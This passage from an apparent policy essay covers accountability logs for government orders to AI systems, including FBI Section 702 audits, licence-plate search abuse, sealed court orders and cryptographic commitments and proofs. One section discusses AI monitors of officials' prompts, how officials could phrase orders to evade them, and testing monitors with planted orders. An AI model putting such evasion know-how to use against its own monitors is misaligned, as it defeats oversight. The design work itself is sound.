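Outsiders may struggle to get any records. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* says that agencies often redact, delay or refuse them, and that Flock has advised agencies to consider removing licence plates and search reasons. If the ministry's log were public from the start, citizens would not have to request entries one agency at a time.

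### The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data

The FBI's experience shows what professional readers can do with a closed log. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The data includes messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search it for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

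The FBI records these searches, and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review samples of them and report violations to the court that supervises the programme. The court reported more than 278,000 improper searches in an opinion released in May 2023. They included searches for people arrested during the protests of 2020 and a single batch covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the batch said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the department's lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to such activity.

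The stated purpose of the donor search was legitimate and specific, so a rule against vague reasons would not have caught the problem. The reviewers found it by asking what evidence connected each donor to the purpose. The public could not have done this, because the logs and the evidence were secret.

The FBI then changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to including Section 702 data in a search, write a justification before they could read the results, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, although part of the drop comes from a change in how it counts them.

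In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI was no longer running as many improper searches as before. The same review described a filter in one FBI system that let staff pick out an American's communications without the system treating this as a search. The department's lawyers learned of the filter only in 2024. Auditors who sample a log can't find searches it didn't record, so the official count may have fallen more than the actual number of searches.

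### How many false alarms a monitor raises

Suppose one of the ministry's mandates each month is improper, and a monitor flags 1% of the proper ones by mistake. At 60 mandates a day, the log gains 1,800 in 30 days, so the monitor raises about 18 false alarms. If it also catches the improper mandate, the inspector has about 19 to review. At three hours each, that takes about 57 hours a month, which one person can manage.

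Now suppose the monitor reads prompts, with the same error rate and one improper prompt a month. At 200,000 prompts a day, it would read six million in 30 days and raise about 60,000 false alarms. Checking each for ten minutes would take inspectors 10,000 hours a month, the work of more than 60 full-time staff. After several thousand innocent prompts, a tired reviewer might well miss the improper one. Cloudflare left some of its alerts off because they similarly produced too many false alarms.

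More generally, let N be the number of entries, m the number of improper ones, d the share of improper entries that the monitor catches, and f the share of innocent entries that it flags. The fraction of alarms that are real is then

dm / (dm + f(N − m)).

If the log contains one improper entry and the monitor always catches it, half the alarms are real when f is about 1/N. That means one false alarm per 1,800 mandates, which a careful reviewer might come close to, and one per six million prompts, which is far beyond any plausible reviewer.

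Grouping the prompts by officer greatly reduces false alarms. If 5,000 officers send the prompts and the monitor judges each officer's whole month at once, a 1% error rate produces 50 false alarms instead of 60,000. Grouping also makes many abuses easier to spot, because a jealous officer rarely searches only once. For example, 124 searches for one private car in two months look abnormal, even if each search, labelled "investigation", would look normal on its own. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* describes a similar pattern, 400 searches for one plate with the reason "sus", and rightly concludes that the searches don't prove misuse but that someone should investigate them.

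A monitor that flags repetition would miss the journalist order, because the official signed it once, during office hours, with a case number. Someone has to read such orders individually and compare their scope with their purpose. The mandates are few enough for a person to read every one, so the overseers don't need to rely on a filter.

### What automated and AI monitors change

Flock's optional "Audit Assistance" tool, introduced in April 2026, automatically scans officers' searches for suspicious activity, such as repeated queries about one car or searches by off-duty officers, and alerts a supervisor. Flock (2026) announced in July that the police in Albany, Georgia, had dismissed five officers after an internal audit, and credited the tool with flagging signs of misconduct there. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes further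 dismissals and arrests in Georgia.

Audits that included Flock, a licence-plate search tool, led the Savannah police to dismiss six employees. IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that one of them had lent her login to her husband, a federal immigration agent whose agency had no access to the city's data. Auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates across six states under her name. The account was valid, but the pattern of searches didn't fit a local officer's work. Her husband said all his targets were people his agency wanted to find.

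These cases show that automatic review can find misuse that supervisors had overlooked. But much of the evidence comes from the company that sells the tool, and we can't tell from dismissals how many innocent searches it flags or how many improper ones it misses. Officers who know what triggers an alert can also spread their searches over several weeks or several colleagues' accounts.

Unlike a program that counts repetitions, a language model could read all the ministry's prompts, compare each with its mandate, and flag the use of 2,600 cameras in a burglary case. That would make the first reading affordable, but if the model judged prompts one by one, a 1% error rate would still produce 60,000 false alarms. Without the case file, neither the model nor a human reader could tell whether the journalist was a burglar's associate.

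Using an AI model as the monitor also creates new risks. Officials could phrase an order to suit the monitor's habits, or ask the ministry's own AI system to do it for them. If the monitor and that system are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

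The overseers can measure a monitor by planting test orders. With a court's permission, they could enter 20 fictional improper orders a year. Each would carry a commitment that later proves it was a test, and the gate would block any real search under it. If the monitor flags 14, the estimated catch rate for orders like these is 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The overseers should test the human inspectors in the same way.

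### Who is paid and protected to watch

A domain owner watches the certificate logs because a false certificate could harm its business. Few people have a similar reason to check a stranger's camera order. Journalists will read the log as long as they find stories in it, and volunteers will read it as long as they have time, but a state can't count on either group for decades.

The police forces themselves had little reason to check the logs. Covering Katy News' *Flock tracks the police, too* describes a Texas officer whom prosecutors accuse of tracking his former wife for five months. The system logged the searches, but police opened an investigation only when she complained, six months after the last search. He has pleaded not guilty. Katy's police now audit every officer's searches each quarter, but they have not said whether any audit flagged his searches at the time.

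Voluntary tools have also left gaps. Flock says that just over a third of its customers had switched on Audit Assistance by mid-August 2026. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reports that the company will make the tool compulsory by the end of the year, suspend flagged users during a review, and require case codes. Only 13 states require police to audit license plate searches, according to a New York University count.

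The ministry's log therefore needs at least one reader with a salary and a legal duty to read every mandate. Reading them all is about one full-time job, not counting the time to open suspicious files. This inspector should work for parliament or the audit office. She needs a fixed term, a budget that the ministry can't cut, and the power to open commitments and demand case files without the ministry's consent. The law should also protect outside readers by stating that anyone may copy and republish the public entries. Van Pelt reports that Flock sent Have I Been Flocked a takedown notice that described audit logs as a threat to public safety.

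Somebody must also watch the inspector. After the Milwaukee case, the city's police audited their other Flock searches. FOX6's *Milwaukee police Flock misuse, detective accused of misconduct* reports that the audit found 20 searches by a detective who had looked up two people's cars and entered "test" and "training" as the reasons. According to the complaint, he admitted tracking them. Jannene notes that this detective had a role in investigating the first officer. The inspector will be able to look up which cars the police are tracking, so each time she opens a commitment, the log should record it in an entry that a different institution has to read.

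## Recording sealed court orders without revealing them

The public entry for the burglary order hides the van's number plate, but it still shows that the police are searching 40 cameras in two districts for the van used in three warehouse burglaries. A burglar who reads the log could get rid of the van that evening. Even a careful entry for an order like this gives away too much, so the ministry will ask a judge to seal the order, which means keeping it from the public.

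### Why investigators need secrecy

The case for sealing an order is strong while an investigation is running. A suspect who learns of the order can flee, destroy evidence or threaten witnesses. Unsealing one file can also warn the suspect's associates in a related case. Courts have a further reason to wait, because they can still inform the public later but cannot take information back once it is released.

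Sealing also protects people who did nothing wrong. If the van turns out to belong to a florist, a permanent public record that the police suspected her of burglary could drive away her customers. This reason still applies after the investigation ends, but it only justifies hiding her identity, not the whole order.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, ruled on requests for secret surveillance. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, Smith (2012) calls temporary secrecy reasonable and necessary but objects that the secrecy almost never ends.

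### Seals that nobody lifts

From 1995 through 2007, magistrate judges in Houston issued 3,886 electronic surveillance orders under seal "until further order of the court". In 2008, 99.8% of them, all but about eight, were still sealed. They stayed secret by default, because the judges had set no end date and almost never had a reason to return to a file after the investigation closed. *Kudzu in the Courthouse* (Smith, 2009) offers only anecdotal evidence that other courts were the same. It also cites a survey of one Texas federal court that found more than 5,000 orders and warrants since 1995 still under seal.

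Nobody knew how many such orders existed nationally. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, found 15,177 completely sealed cases among the 97,155 that magistrate judges handled in 2006. But it excluded cases if the public could see any information about them, even when every document was secret. Smith's staff looked at the dockets of three courts, took the lowest share of sealed orders they found (40%), and applied it to the country. Smith then adjusted for other types of case and for the share of Houston's sealed orders that concerned electronic surveillance, and estimated that there were more than 30,000 surveillance orders a year. He calls the figure tentative, and it rests on very few courts.

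Secrecy also prevented appeals. The target has the best reason to appeal but doesn't know about the order. The phone or internet company knows about it, but its privacy isn't at stake and the government pays most of its costs. The government can appeal when a judge denies its request, but a defeat could create a binding precedent, so it is better off waiting for another judge. For example, several courts ruled that investigators need a warrant to collect the digits people type after a call connects, which can include bank account numbers. The Justice Department never appealed, and the FBI kept requesting the data.

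Prosecutors also found a way to get more secrecy than the law was meant to provide. The law automatically seals an order to record the numbers a phone dials, but not an order for a customer's stored records. In many districts, prosecutors put both requests into one application, so the automatic seal covered everything. A log's rules should therefore require a separate entry for each legal power an order uses, so that sealing one entry does not seal the others.

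Many of the people under surveillance were probably innocent. Judges issued thousands of phone location orders without probable cause, but when the Justice Department had to list the prosecutions that followed such orders, it found 255 over about seven years. The comparison is rough because one suspect may be the subject of several orders. People who are never charged have no trial at which they might learn of the surveillance.

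### Judge Smith's cover sheet

Smith proposed that a prosecutor fill in a one-page form for each application, and that the court almost always make it public even if everything else stays sealed. The form has eight items. For a sealed version of the burglary order, it might look like this:

| Item | Sealed burglary order |
|---|---|
| Agency applying | Police ministry |
| Legal authority | Police Data Act, section 14(2) |
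| Type of access | Search of number-plate camera records |
| Type of crime | Burglary |
| Who must supply the data | Roads agency |
| Seal, and for how long | Yes, 180 days |
| Delayed notice to the target, and for how long | Yes, 180 days |
| First request, or numbers of related cases | First request |

The form would let anyone count orders by agency, power and crime, and show when to ask for the sealed file. Smith also wanted each sealing order to give reasons, explain why blacking out a few details would not be enough, and state when or how the seal would end. He limited his own seals to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation was still going on or there was another good reason.

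A paper form can't show that the order the court eventually opens is the one the judge signed. The police could replace the sealed file before then, and the cover sheet would still match. The form can also reveal too much. In a small country where burglary investigations with camera searches are rare, burglars who see the form may guess that it is about them.

### Committing to a sealed order

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic version of Smith's proposal. Judges, police agencies and technology companies all post to one public, append-only log. When a judge issues a secret order, she posts a commitment to its text and the date the seal ends. The court can add anything from the cover sheet it considers safe.

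Suppose the judge seals the burglary order on 3 March for 180 days, until 30 August. She could commit to it as follows.

1. Her computer generates a random string *r* of 256 bits.
2. It appends *r* to the text of the order, *m*, and computes the commitment *c* = SHA-256(*m*, *r*).
3. The court posts *c* and the date 30 August. It keeps *m* and *r* secret.
4. On 30 August, it publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with *c*.

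As with a hashed number plate, the random string stops people from guessing the contents. A burglar could write out the likely text of an order with his own plate in it, but to check his guess he would also have to guess the random string, which is one of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a number with 78 digits. The court can't later present a different order as the one it committed to, because it would need two inputs with the same hash.

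Anyone can copy a commitment today and try to break it with a more powerful computer in 2060. For very sensitive records, Frankle and colleagues point to Pedersen commitments, which hide the text even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. But someone with a large quantum computer could make a Pedersen commitment appear to match a different order. For police orders that the court will open within a year or two, the hash should be good enough.

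### Proving that a search matches a sealed order

If the order is secret, the public can't check whether the police searched only for the van it names. The gate described earlier checks this, but the public has to trust whoever runs it. Frankle and colleagues let the public check for itself with a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

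In this case, the judge posts a separate commitment to the van's number plate, *c*₁, and gives the ministry its random string, *r*₁, along with the order. When the AI system searches for a plate, the ministry posts a new commitment to that plate, *c*₂, made with a new string, *r*₂. It then proves this statement:

"I know a plate *p* and strings *r*₁ and *r*₂ such that SHA-256(*p*, *r*₁) = *c*₁ and SHA-256(*p*, *r*₂) = *c*₂."

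The statement is true only if the two commitments, which look unrelated, contain the same plate. The ministry's software translates the statement into a long series of arithmetic steps and produces a proof that the ministry knows secret values that satisfy every step. If the system had searched for the journalist's car under the burglary order, the ministry could not produce a valid proof, and everyone could see that the proof was missing.

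The company that supplies the data (here the roads agency) posts a commitment to its answer and a proof that it supplied only what the order allowed. This step may be harder in practice, because Frankle and colleagues tested messages of at most 1,232 bytes, and an answer containing weeks of camera records could be millions of times larger.

Each proof was 287 bytes, and a reader could check the simplest kinds in a few milliseconds. Creating a proof took a few seconds to a couple of minutes on a 16-core computer. If the ministry had to prove something about each of its 200,000 daily prompts, and each proof took five seconds to create, it would need about a dozen such computers. It would need far fewer if only searches under sealed orders required proofs.

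This proof identifies the judge's commitment, so readers learn which order led to a search and when. Frankle and colleagues therefore also tested a less specific proof, which shows only that the search matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. Checking this second proof took about a third of a second with 1,000 orders.

These proofs depend on a setup step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later create valid-looking proofs of false statements, so a ministry must never run the setup alone. If several institutions run it together, only one of them has to destroy its share of the numbers to prevent this. Frankle and colleagues suggest the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, ideally with bodies from other branches of government.

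Like the gate, the proof can't show whether the order was proper. If the head of investigations persuaded a judge to seal the journalist order, each search for the journalist's car would come with a valid proof, and outsiders could no longer see the details that made the order look odd, such as the 2,600 cameras. An official with something to hide will therefore prefer sealed orders, so the inspector should read every one while it is still sealed.

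A different proof could restore some of the clues. Frankle and colleagues note that their software can in principle prove many other statements, such as that one number is less than another. A court could require proof that a sealed order covers fewer than 100 cameras, and the public would see the journalist order fail this test.

### Counting orders without pooling the data

The public also needs totals, such as how many sealed orders concerned journalists last year. Each court knows its own number but may not want other courts to see it. Secure multiparty computation lets the courts calculate the total without showing each other their numbers.

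A sum is the easiest case. Suppose three courts have 14, 9 and 31 such orders. Each court splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when only the last three digits of the sum are kept. It then sends one share to each of three servers run by different institutions.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Court's secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 583 | 317 | 114 | 14 |
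| Court B | 126 | 742 | 141 | 9 |
| Court C | 668 | 85 | 278 | 31 |
| Server's total | 377 | 144 | 533 | |

Each server adds up its column, again ignoring thousands, and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to 1,054, so the answer is 54. Even two servers that share their columns can't work out any court's number. But with only three courts, each court can subtract its own number from the answer and learn the sum of the other two, so the method works better with many participants.

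Frankle and colleagues wanted a system that could cover the roughly 900 US federal judges. They first tried a simple program for sums, which keeps the inputs secret as long as two institutions don't work together to uncover them. It added numbers from 400 parties in just under 75 seconds. A more general program, in which all judges shared the calculation equally, needed nearly eight minutes for 300 judges.

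The next design followed the structure of the court system. Each judge sends one share of their numbers to each of the twelve regional appeals courts, which alone do the calculation. Adding up numbers from 1,000 judges this way took less than 20 seconds. Judges can go offline after sending their shares, and their numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest.

Questions with a threshold, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, are much slower. The twelve-court version handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the equal version needed for 35. Large runs took tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that comes out twice a year. But all the participants ran on a single computer with made-up data, and timing for the twelve-court version began only after the shares had arrived. In real courts, network delays and reminding judges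 who forget to send their numbers would add to the time.

If all sealed orders go into one log with no dummy entries, anyone can count them without these methods. Joint computation is useful for facts inside the sealed text, such as the type of crime or whether the target is a journalist.

### Judges, colluding agencies and quiet courts

Frankle and colleagues trust courts to follow the rules, though they expect judges to forget expired seals and court staff to be curious about other courts. They assume that police agencies and companies may lie. These assumptions are reasonable for the abuses they had in mind. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to listen in on a love interest. Under their design, no judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor's office could not have proved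 that its requests matched one.

A judge who colludes with the ministry is more dangerous. She can approve improper orders, refuse to open them when the seal ends, and report false totals. The public would notice the refusal but not the false totals. Requiring a second judge from another court to approve long seals would help, unless the government has captured both courts.

The design also fails if the police and the company collude, because they can post nothing or post consistent false entries. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to catch this by asking for the log entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. But an official who wants to find a journalist's sources does not plan to go to trial. The risk is greater with AI systems because the same ministry may run both the system that makes the request and the database that answers it. In that case, only a gate that rejects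 unlogged orders and is controlled by someone outside the ministry can stop this.

The presence of a commitment in the log can also reveal a secret. If a court seals one order a year, the only criminal gang in its district may guess that a new entry concerns them. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting a regional court post the entry, or using a group signature, which proves that some judge in a group signed without revealing which one.

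A log could also add dummy entries. Suppose the courts seal about two of the ministry's orders a day, and the log always posts ten sealed entries a day, most of them commitments to a blank page. A burglar reading the log can't tell whether the courts sealed any real orders that day. The ministry can't use a dummy to authorize a search, because it has to show the gate a real order behind the commitment. When the seals end, the court opens the dummies too, and readers can check that they are blank. Until then, nobody outside the courts can count the real orders from the log, so the courts would have to publish totals.

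### Opening orders on a set date

In Frankle and colleagues' design, a member of the public has to request an order after its seal ends, and the judge can release it or refuse and explain why. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the team worked, points out that the public would at least learn of a refusal. The court must also have kept the order's text and the random string, because nobody can open the commitment without the string.

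Opening the order by default would be safer. The judge could give five trustees the date, and encrypt the text and the string so that any three trustees together can decrypt them. For the burglary order, this could work as follows.

1. On 31 July, the log's software warns the court that the seal ends in 30 days.
2. If the investigation is still open, a judge can extend the seal by up to 180 days. The extension gets a public entry with its own end date.
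3. If no extension is in the log on 30 August, the trustees decrypt the order and publish it.

A forgotten file would then become public instead of staying secret forever. A clerk who misses the deadline could also expose a live police investigation, but two warnings and a short grace period would reduce that risk. The trustees should be as independent of each other as the log's witnesses, so that three of them are unlikely to collude and open an order early.

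*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for an anonymity network, a system that hides who is visiting which website. Under this design, police could ask to identify a user suspected of a crime. A group of independent bodies votes on each request and must cooperate to decrypt the user's identity, which only the police receive. The group records every request and decision in a "translucent ledger", which shows the public a general overview of activity in real time and the full details after a delay.

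Wagner and colleagues expect users who notice a pattern of abuse to leave the network. Citizens can't opt out of their police force, so the overview helps them only if a court or parliament acts on it. The overview is still worth including in a log of sealed orders, because it would show a sudden rise in their number long before the first one was unsealed.

Opening an order in full would harm the innocent florist. The court would want to black out her number plate, but then readers could no longer check the hash, which covers the whole text. The judge should therefore make a separate commitment for each field of the order. On 30 August, the trustees could open the purpose, the cameras and the dates and leave the plate closed. The florist should receive the string for the plate so she can confirm that the order named her van. Smith likewise wants the law to require that targets be told, with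 delays only for specific reasons such as a risk to someone's safety.

### What courts have done since

American courts have moved slowly, and on paper, towards publishing the existence of secret orders. In 2013, the journalist Jason Leopold asked the federal trial court in Washington, DC, to unseal surveillance orders from closed investigations. Prosecutors told the court that they could not provide a complete list of the relevant docket numbers. With a log of numbered entries, they could have produced that list immediately.

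The trial court agreed that the public may normally see records of this kind, but refused most of the request because unsealing them would take too much work. The appeals court reversed that decision in July 2020. Garland (2020), in *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold*, held that the workload may affect how and when a court releases records, but not whether it ever does. The trial court had estimated that one part of the work would take almost twenty 40-hour weeks. Garland replied that five people could do it in four weeks, or in two weeks a year over two years. He also held that the docket itself is a court record, since opening documents while hiding the index to them makes little sense.

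The ruling has limits. Leopold and the press group that joined him asked only about closed investigations and accepted that the government could black out names. They also did not object to letting the government decide in good faith when an investigation is closed, which leaves an important decision with the agency under scrutiny. The court did not rule on wiretaps, for which Congress has set a stricter secrecy rule.

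The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had joined Leopold, reports in *Federal court issues win for public access* that the trial court issued a standing order in January 2022 on how to make such records public, and that the parties ended the case that March. Other courts publish lists, such as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *List of Docket Numbers*, which covers applications from the second half of 2022. One entry, similar to Smith's cover sheet, shows that on 5 July prosecutors applied for records of one account in a fraud investigation, in a case that is still marked as sealed.

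The British government tried to keep even the existence of a case secret when Apple challenged its power to issue technical capability notices, which can require a company to be able to hand over users' data. The Home Secretary argued that revealing the claim, or who had brought it, would damage national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, excluded journalists and the media's lawyers from a hearing in March 2025, LBC reported. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) then rejected the government's argument and published the "bare details" of the case. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the judges called a hearing held without any public sign of its existence "a truly extraordinary step".

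The ruling supports publishing that a secret order or case exists while hiding the rest. But newspapers had reported on the dispute since February, so the tribunal revealed little new, and it might decide differently about an order that the public had not heard of. Its detailed reasons are in a private judgment.

It is unclear whether any court has adopted a cryptographic docket. In 2018, MIT CSAIL said that Frankle's team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, and Smith hoped that court administrators would take up the idea. Readers of the Washington state list must trust the clerk, as they must with any ordinary docket. The court could start by adding a commitment to each line and sending the list's hash to a few outside witnesses, without publishing more about the cases than it does now.

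## Intelligence and military orders: what can be published, and when

A court can usually open a sealed police order within a year or two. An intelligence service may need to hide an order for decades, and an army may need to hide that it is giving an unusual number of orders. But exempting both from the log would let other officials avoid it. If the head of investigations expected the inspector to read his order about a journalist, he could ask the intelligence service to run the search instead.

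### The case for secrecy

Suppose an intelligence service orders its AI system to search intercepted calls for mentions of a missile shipment through a certain port. If the smugglers read that order, they learn that the service knows about the port. They may find and kill the informant or, if the service was listening to a phone, throw the phone away. The service then loses that source for all later cases, so it will want to keep old orders secret as well as current ones.

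Armies depend on surprise, and ships and aircraft take time to move, so an enemy who reads an order to plan a landing can prepare for it. Intelligence services commonly share reports with allies on condition that the allies don't pass them on. If the log revealed an order based on an ally's report, that ally might share less afterwards, even if the disclosure hurt nobody.

A denial can also reveal information. If an agency truthfully denied watching one embassy, its silence about another would look like confirmation. British and American agencies therefore often refuse to confirm or deny such claims, whether or not they are true.

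The information at stake can be valuable. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that, according to the US government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' communications. The figure doesn't show how much of this the agencies could have learned in other ways.

These are good reasons to keep orders from foreign readers, but weaker reasons to keep them from a judge or legislator with a security clearance. Each additional reader still adds some risk of a leak.

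### What timing and numbers reveal

An enemy may be able to learn about military plans without reading the orders. In both world wars, radio analysts inferred military preparations from the number, timing and origin of messages they couldn't decode. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies exploited this by broadcasting dummy traffic for an army group that did not exist.

Suppose the defence ministry signs about 20 orders a day to its AI systems and posts a commitment to each, which fixes the text without revealing it. If the number varies randomly around that average, it will exceed 33 on about one day a year. In the five days before an operation, staff need new mandates for reconnaissance, fuel, transport and targeting, and the number rises to 75 a day. A foreign analyst who only counts entries can tell that something is about to happen. If each regional command had its own log, she could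 also guess the region.

Foreign intelligence services would almost certainly monitor such a log automatically. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly outsiders react to new entries in certificate logs. They created 11 internet host names with random 12-character labels and revealed them only by obtaining certificates, which put the names in the logs. Outside computers first looked up each name between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after it appeared. For nine of the 11 names, someone tried to open a web connection within about one to two hours. One machine, which Scheitle and colleagues thought was probably malicious, also scanned 30 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. It was in a network known for ignoring complaints of abuse.

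Those entries contained names that strangers could look up, so the experiment shows that outsiders watch public logs closely, but not that they can learn anything from numbers alone. The history of radio analysis provides evidence that they can.

### Five degrees of openness

The state can choose among five options, or combine several of them.

| Option | Misuse it can expose | What an enemy can learn | Whom the public must trust |
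|---|---|---|---|
| No log | Only what an insider or a leak reveals | Nothing | Everyone who can give orders |
| Closed log with cleared overseers | Any order that the overseers read and recognise as improper | Nothing, unless a reader leaks | The overseers, and whoever appoints and clears them |
| Public commitments with closed contents | Orders that someone later alters, backdates or destroys | The number and timing of orders | Whoever may read the contents |
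| Public counts | Sudden growth, or use of a power that should be idle | The rough scale of activity | Whoever counts, and whoever defines what to count |
| Full publication after a delay | Any abuse visible in the text, but late | Old methods, and any sources still in use | Whoever decides when the delay ends |

Keeping no log becomes riskier as AI systems replace the staff who might have objected to an order or testified about it.

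### Closed logs and cleared overseers

The United States keeps something like a closed log of covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve each operation in a written document called a finding, which names every agency that will take a significant part. In an emergency, the president can approve an operation first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress receive the finding, normally before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit access to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on each committee.

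Some of these rules are a response to the Iran-Contra affair. In November 1985, the CIA helped to ship missiles to Iran without a finding. President Reagan signed one in December to approve the shipment retroactively. In January 1986 he signed another, authorizing further sales and instructing the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. That month, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed the signed December finding because he thought it would embarrass the president. Congress banned retroactive findings in 1991.

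Overseers who see a secret order may still be unable to judge it. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's safe so that he could later prove he had raised concerns. Someone in his position today might have to judge an AI system's settings in a single meeting. Overseers with security clearance need cleared experts to advise them and enough time to read the material.

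Overseers with access to classified material, such as the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, can also report to the public. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post that favours renewing the surveillance programme, summarises a report by the board's staff. The staff learned that searches for Americans' communications had helped agencies stop several threats to life and infrastructure. They also worried that stricter rules might have made FBI agents reluctant to carry out proper searches, which is a real drawback of recording everything. Citizens can't check these conclusions, but the staff had access to evidence that the public will never see.

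Governments can easily weaken a body like this. President Trump removed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needs for formal decisions.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers and public bodies to register most high-risk AI systems in a public database. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities, typically data protection authorities, can read. These entries omit the description of a system's data and operating logic, which a reader would need to judge the system. Most of the Act's duties for such systems start only in December 2027, so there is little experience of the register yet.

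The register would show that the police have a camera search system, but even its authorized readers couldn't see whom the police search for. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police borrowed an army's system, the Act would cover that use. But it probably wouldn't cover the intelligence service's search for the journalist's sources, because the service would call the search a matter of national security.

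A closed log can have outside witnesses too, but they would see the number of entries in each checkpoint. A foreign archive that countersigned a checkpoint every hour could detect the ministry's surge from 20 orders a day to 75.

### Commitments and padding

If the White House had posted a public commitment to each finding, then once somebody opened the commitment to the December 1985 finding, readers would have seen that the finding was dated after the November shipment. Poindexter could still have destroyed the text, but the commitment would have remained as evidence that a document was missing. Public commitments therefore help against officials who falsify or destroy records, even if the public can't read the orders.

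Commitments don't help anyone recognise an order as improper, and their number reveals how many orders the ministry gives. The ministry can hide a surge in orders by adding dummy entries to the log, as courts can for sealed orders. For example, it could add enough dummies each day to post exactly 100 commitments.

| | Real orders | Dummies | Entries the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 80 | 100 |
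| Day before the operation | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The entries also have to appear at regular intervals, one every 14.4 minutes, or an enemy could recognise the real orders by their timing. An order for a supply convoy can wait that long, but an air defence system can't wait 14 minutes for permission to fire at a missile. It would need a standing mandate that the ministry had logged in advance, with the individual shots recorded in a closed log.

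The ministry must also set the number of daily entries high enough. If it posted 100 a day but issued 130 orders a day for five days, 150 orders would still be waiting at the end, and a new order would take a day and a half to reach the log. Posting extra entries or raising the limit in a crisis would reveal the surge. Posting 500 commitments a day from the start would be better, and at 32 bytes each they would take up only 16 kilobytes a day.

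Padding hides the count from citizens as well. After a year, the public knows only that the ministry gave at most 36,500 orders. The ministry could permanently increase its use of AI systems from 20 orders a day to 80, and no reader would notice.

One way to restore some of this information is to publish a yearly total with a proof. The ministry attaches a hidden flag to each entry, with b = 1 for a real order and b = 0 for a dummy. It uses a Pedersen commitment, which has the form

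C = gᵇhʳ,

where g and h are fixed public values and r is a new random number for each entry. Multiplying all the year's commitments together gives g to the power B times h to the power R, where B is the sum of the flags and R is the sum of the random numbers. If the ministry publishes B and R, anyone can check that the total B matches the 36,500 entries, but nobody can tell from it which entries were real.

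Each entry also needs a zero-knowledge proof that its flag is 0 or 1. Otherwise the ministry could reduce the total by hiding a flag of −50 in one entry. The gate must refuse to act on any order with a flag of 0, so that the ministry can't pass off real orders as dummies. With these checks, citizens would trust the gate instead of the ministry for the total.

A yearly total reveals little about a short operation. At 20 orders a day, the ministry gives 7,300 a year. Five days at 75 orders a day would add 275 to that total, or less than 4%. Daily totals would show the increase, which would defeat the purpose of the padding.

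### Proving that secret actions follow secret rules

Sometimes even the rule is sensitive. Suppose a court has allowed an intelligence service's AI system to search calls on a certain satellite network if the caller is abroad and two analysts have approved. Publishing that rule would reveal that the service can intercept the network.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a way for the public to check that secret actions comply with secret law. According to Frankle and colleagues, the paper concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a court interprets the law in secret. Such a scheme could work as follows for the satellite rule.

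1. The court writes the rule as a program, L, which reads the record of a search and answers "yes" if the search is lawful. It posts a commitment to L.
2. For each search, the service posts a commitment to a record, x, with the network, the caller's location and the analysts' approvals.
3. The service posts a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know L and x that match these two commitments, and L(x) is yes."

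If only one analyst had approved the search, L(x) would be "no" and the service couldn't produce the proof. It also couldn't switch to a more permissive rule, because the proof must match the court's commitment.

Goldwasser and Park claim that under their scheme nobody can backdate a record and any deletion is accountable. They also claim that the contents stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power, which matters for secrets that must be kept for decades. They write that the scheme could run directly on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and that a simpler version with weaker guarantees could run on Bitcoin. In one variant, an agency has to pay a fee that depends on the secret contents of its records, for example if they show that it broke a regulation.

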